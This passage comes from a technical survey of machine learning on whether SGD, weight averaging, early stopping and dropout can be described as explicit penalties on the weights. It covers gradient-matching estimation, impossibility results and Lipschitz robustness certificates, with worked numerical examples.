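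The full-batch runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the fixed, larger dataset. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD reached 95.20%.

Without any altered images, SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after Geiping and colleagues tuned it for this case. Penalised full-batch training reached 89.17%, so it beat default SGD but not tuned SGD. Comparisons between averaging and norm penalties need equally careful tuning on both sides.

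Replacing SGD with full-batch training and a penalty is useful for theory but wasteful in practice. The penalty requires a second gradient for each block, computed after a small step along the first, so each pass over the data takes about twice as much computation. The full-batch run also made ten times as many passes, so it took roughly 20 times as much computation as SGD.

The penalty in these experiments limits gradients with respect to the weights and does not directly encourage small norms or low rank. Geiping and colleagues replaced the noise of SGD but kept weight decay, which is a Frobenius penalty, in every run.

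### A penalty that needs the right optimiser

Gradient descent on a product of matrices tends towards low rank, and in Razin and Cohen's example it does so while every norm grows. Dan Zhao (2022), in *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks*, tried to get the same result from a single matrix with the penalty

‖W‖_* / ‖W‖_F

This ratio does not depend on overall scale. It is 1 for any matrix of rank 1, at most √r for rank r, and 1.26 for diag(3,1). In Razin and Cohen's example, it falls from 1.41 when the unknown entry is 0 to 1.01 when the entry is 10, so minimising it favours a large entry, as gradient descent does.

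The task was to complete a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from some of its entries. The table gives the test error, with the effective rank in brackets. At depth 1, training adjusts the matrix directly, and at depth 3 it adjusts three factors.

| Optimiser and depth | No penalty | Nuclear norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 | 0.83 (72) | 0.82 (59) | 0.81 (67) |
| Gradient descent, 3 | 0.00001 (5) | 0.24 (4) | 0.51 (3) |
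| Adam, 1 | 1.00 (79) | 0.36 (6) | 0.0000004 (5) |
| Adam, 3 | 0.04 (6) | 0.30 (5) | 0.0000004 (5) |
| RMSProp, 1 | 0.80 (70) | 0.05 (8) | 0.0002 (6) |
| Adagrad, 1 | 0.80 (70) | 0.12 (8) | 0.58 (31) |

At depth 1, Adam and the ratio penalty recovered the matrix together, but neither helped alone. This is probably because the unknown entries get no gradient from the loss and only a tiny one from the penalty. If the gradients for a known and an unknown entry are 1 and 0.00001, gradient descent moves the unknown entry 100,000 times more slowly. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so both entries move at similar speeds. This can't be the whole explanation, because Adagrad also rescales each gradient and did much worse. Based on an approximate analysis, Zhao suggests that the effect of the gradient's variance on Adam's steps matters.

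Combining Adam with the penalty also worked on MovieLens100K, a set of film ratings from 1 to 5. When Zhao trained on 90% of the ratings at depth 1, the root-mean-square error was 2.81 using gradient descent, with or without the penalty. It was 1.84 using Adam alone and 0.92 using Adam with the penalty. More specialised models reached between 0.88 and 0.96.

A swap experiment with only one optimiser can therefore mislead about what a penalty can do. The ratio penalty looks useless at depth 1 under gradient descent and harmful at depth 3, where it pushed the effective rank below the true rank. Similarly, SWA might beat a nuclear penalty under SGD and lose to it under AdamW. Zhao also doubts that Adam and the penalty together reproduce the effect of depth, although they reach the same rank and a similarly low error.

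### Estimating a penalty by gradient matching

In these studies, the researchers chose a penalty first and then tested it. Rudoler and colleagues estimate it from the trained weights. Suppose that a procedure ends at weights ŵ. If these weights minimise the loss plus a penalty, the two gradients must cancel:

∇L(ŵ) + λ₁∇R₁(ŵ) + λ₂∇R₂(ŵ) + … = 0

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are candidate penalties. Each weight gives one equation, and the only unknowns are the penalties' strengths, so ordinary linear regression can estimate them. Retraining with the fitted penalty then tests how well it matches the training procedure.

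Suppose that a procedure for minimising the loss ½‖X − diag(3,1)‖²_F ends at diag(2,1). The negative gradient of the loss there is diag(1,0). The gradient of the spectral norm is also diag(1,0), so a spectral penalty with λ = 1 matches it exactly. If half the squared Frobenius norm is the only candidate penalty, its gradient is diag(2,1) and the best λ is 0.4. Although this explains 80% of the squared gradient, retraining with it leads to diag(2.14, 0.71) instead of diag(2,1).

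Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on networks they had trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared values of the weights. It recovered medium penalty strengths accurately. Very weak penalties affected the weights too little to be recovered accurately. Strong penalties pushed many weights close to zero, where the two types are hard to tell apart because the smoothed absolute-value penalty used in the experiment has the same shape as the squared one.

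Penalties with similar gradients are hard to distinguish, a general problem known as collinearity. At diag(2,2), for example, the gradient of half the squared Frobenius norm is diag(2,2) and that of the nuclear norm is diag(1,1). A Frobenius penalty of strength 0.5 and a nuclear penalty of strength 1 therefore fit equally well, as do many mixtures of the two. We could distinguish them with a second training run that ends at diag(3,1). Rudoler and colleagues therefore suggest combining runs on different datasets or on resampled versions of the same one.

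### Early stopping and dropout

Early stopping in linear regression has a known equivalent penalty. For a direction with curvature a, gradient descent from zero for t steps gives the same weight as a squared penalty of strength

λ_t = a/((1 − ηa)^(−t) − 1)

In the earlier one-weight model, with a = 1, η = 0.5 and a minimum at 3, this strength is 1/3 after two steps. The penalised solution is then 3/(1 + 1/3) = 2.25, which equals the second iterate. After four steps the strength is 1/15.

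With ten weights, the penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries, while one training run provides only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the whole matrix by combining runs on several datasets. They also fitted a diagonal matrix to a single run. This matrix did not match the theoretical penalty, but retraining with it gave the same weights as early stopping. An estimated penalty can therefore reproduce the weights from one run without being the right one.

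Dropout was harder to replace with a penalty. Rudoler and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and fitted a squared penalty on the weights, but the penalty explained only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. They then replaced dropout with the fitted penalty in ten networks with three hidden layers and retrained them from the same starting weights. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.86% without it and 97.85% with the penalty, so the penalty recovered none of dropout's benefit.

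The fitted strengths were around one billionth. All these networks classified every training example correctly, and the gradient of the loss was probably close to zero. Gradient matching measures how far a procedure keeps the weights from a minimum of the loss. If dropout mainly affects which of many minima training reaches, the final gradient contains little information about that effect.

### Gradient matching for averaged weights

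Rudoler and colleagues did not apply the method to SWA, and no one else seems to have published an attempt. They also have a version that compares individual training steps with those expected without the procedure, but it would not help here because SWA leaves the training path unchanged. The comparison would have to use the final average instead.

The SWA algorithm that Izmailov and colleagues introduced starts from a pretrained network, so it can be compared with a penalty from the same starting weights. A researcher could run SWA from those weights, recompute the batch-normalisation statistics, and measure the loss gradient over the whole training set. They could then fit Frobenius, spectral, nuclear and Jacobian penalties to that gradient. The fit would have to include any weight decay used in training, at its known strength. Finally, the researcher could train from the pretrained weights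 again with the fitted penalty and a falling learning rate, but without averaging. If the penalty describes SWA well, the resulting network should have similar predictions, singular values and accuracy to the SWA network.

The quadratic model of late training gives a reason to expect that a norm penalty would match weight averaging poorly. In this model, the averaged weights approach the minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and any fitted penalty vanishes. An average of finitely many iterates still contains some noise, which could look like a penalty, so the experiment would need several runs.

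The smooth asymmetric loss from the discussion of SWA, with its minimum at w = 0, shows another possible outcome. At a learning rate of 0.1 and k = 0.5, the average settles near 0.013, away from the minimum. A ridge penalty pulls towards zero, so it would fit this average only with a strength of about −1. A curvature penalty would fit with a strength of 0.026, the value that theory predicts. If real networks behave like this, gradient matching would point to a curvature penalty, with no direct role for the norm of the weights.

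### Problems where no penalty explains SGD

Even a perfect fit on one problem may not carry over to another. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) studied problems in which every training example contributes a convex loss. They analysed a version of SGD that returns the equal-weight average of all its iterates, so their results apply directly to a form of weight averaging. This version provably generalises. If the solution lies within a distance of 5 from the start and no gradient is longer than 1, the expected excess loss after 10,000 examples is at most 0.05.

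Their basic construction has two weights. The loss is zero at every point (α, 1) with α ≥ 0, and training starts at (0, 0). If the loss is half the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest of these points, gradient descent moves straight up to (0, 1). If the squared length of a vector (x, y) is instead defined as x² + xy + y², gradient descent first moves up and to the right, then straight up. With very small steps, it ends at about (0.19, 1).

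Both endpoints minimise both losses. If gradient descent always chose the minimum with the smallest penalty, its result on the first loss would mean that the penalty at (0, 1) is no larger than at (0.19, 1), and its result on the second would mean the reverse, so the two penalties would be equal. But a squared Frobenius penalty, or any other strictly convex one, is lower halfway between two points with equal penalties. The halfway point also minimises both losses, so neither endpoint has the smallest penalty. Therefore, no strictly convex penalty can describe gradient descent on both problems.

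Dauber and colleagues extended this argument to every penalty that meets a few mild conditions, and proved it for averaged iterates. They then allowed the penalty to depend on the distribution of the data. When the number of weights is at least a small fraction of the number of examples, there are problems where no strongly convex penalty describes what SGD does. For more general penalties, they found a problem where many solutions match SGD's in both training loss and penalty. These solutions vary so much that low training loss and a low penalty alone could not guarantee good results on new data.

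These problems are specially constructed, and Neu and Rosasco show that averaging can match a penalty exactly in linear regression. The theorems rule out a general proof that averaging, or SGD itself, always amounts to some fixed penalty. A close match is still possible on the image classifiers that Chen and Lee trained, but showing it would take separate evidence.

### Guaranteed limits on sensitivity

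A norm constraint can also provide a guarantee that test accuracy does not measure. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in its input. If a network has a Lipschitz bound of K, the difference between two of its outputs changes by at most √2K times the distance the input moves. If the highest output exceeds the next by a margin m, no shift shorter than

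m/(√2K)

can change the predicted class.

In the toy network with W₁ = diag(3,1), the input (1,1) gives the outputs 3 and 1, so m is 2. The spectral norms of the layers give K = 3, and the certified distance is 0.47. The nearest input with a different prediction is 0.63 away, so the guarantee is valid but somewhat conservative.

For a deep network, the guarantee can be too small to matter. In the earlier example of thirty layers with a spectral norm of 3 each, a margin of 10 would certify a distance of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Capping every spectral norm at 1 would certify a distance of 7 for the same margin, although a capped network will usually have smaller margins.

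Weight averaging doesn't cap the spectral norm. If SGD alternates between diag(3.1, 1) and diag(2.9, 1), the average is diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm of 3 is the mean of the two iterates' norms. A spectral penalty of fixed strength pushes the norm down, but it doesn't set a limit in advance either.

An engineer who needs a certified bound can still use averaging with a cap on the spectral norm. The norm is convex, so if every set of collected weights satisfies the cap, their average does too.
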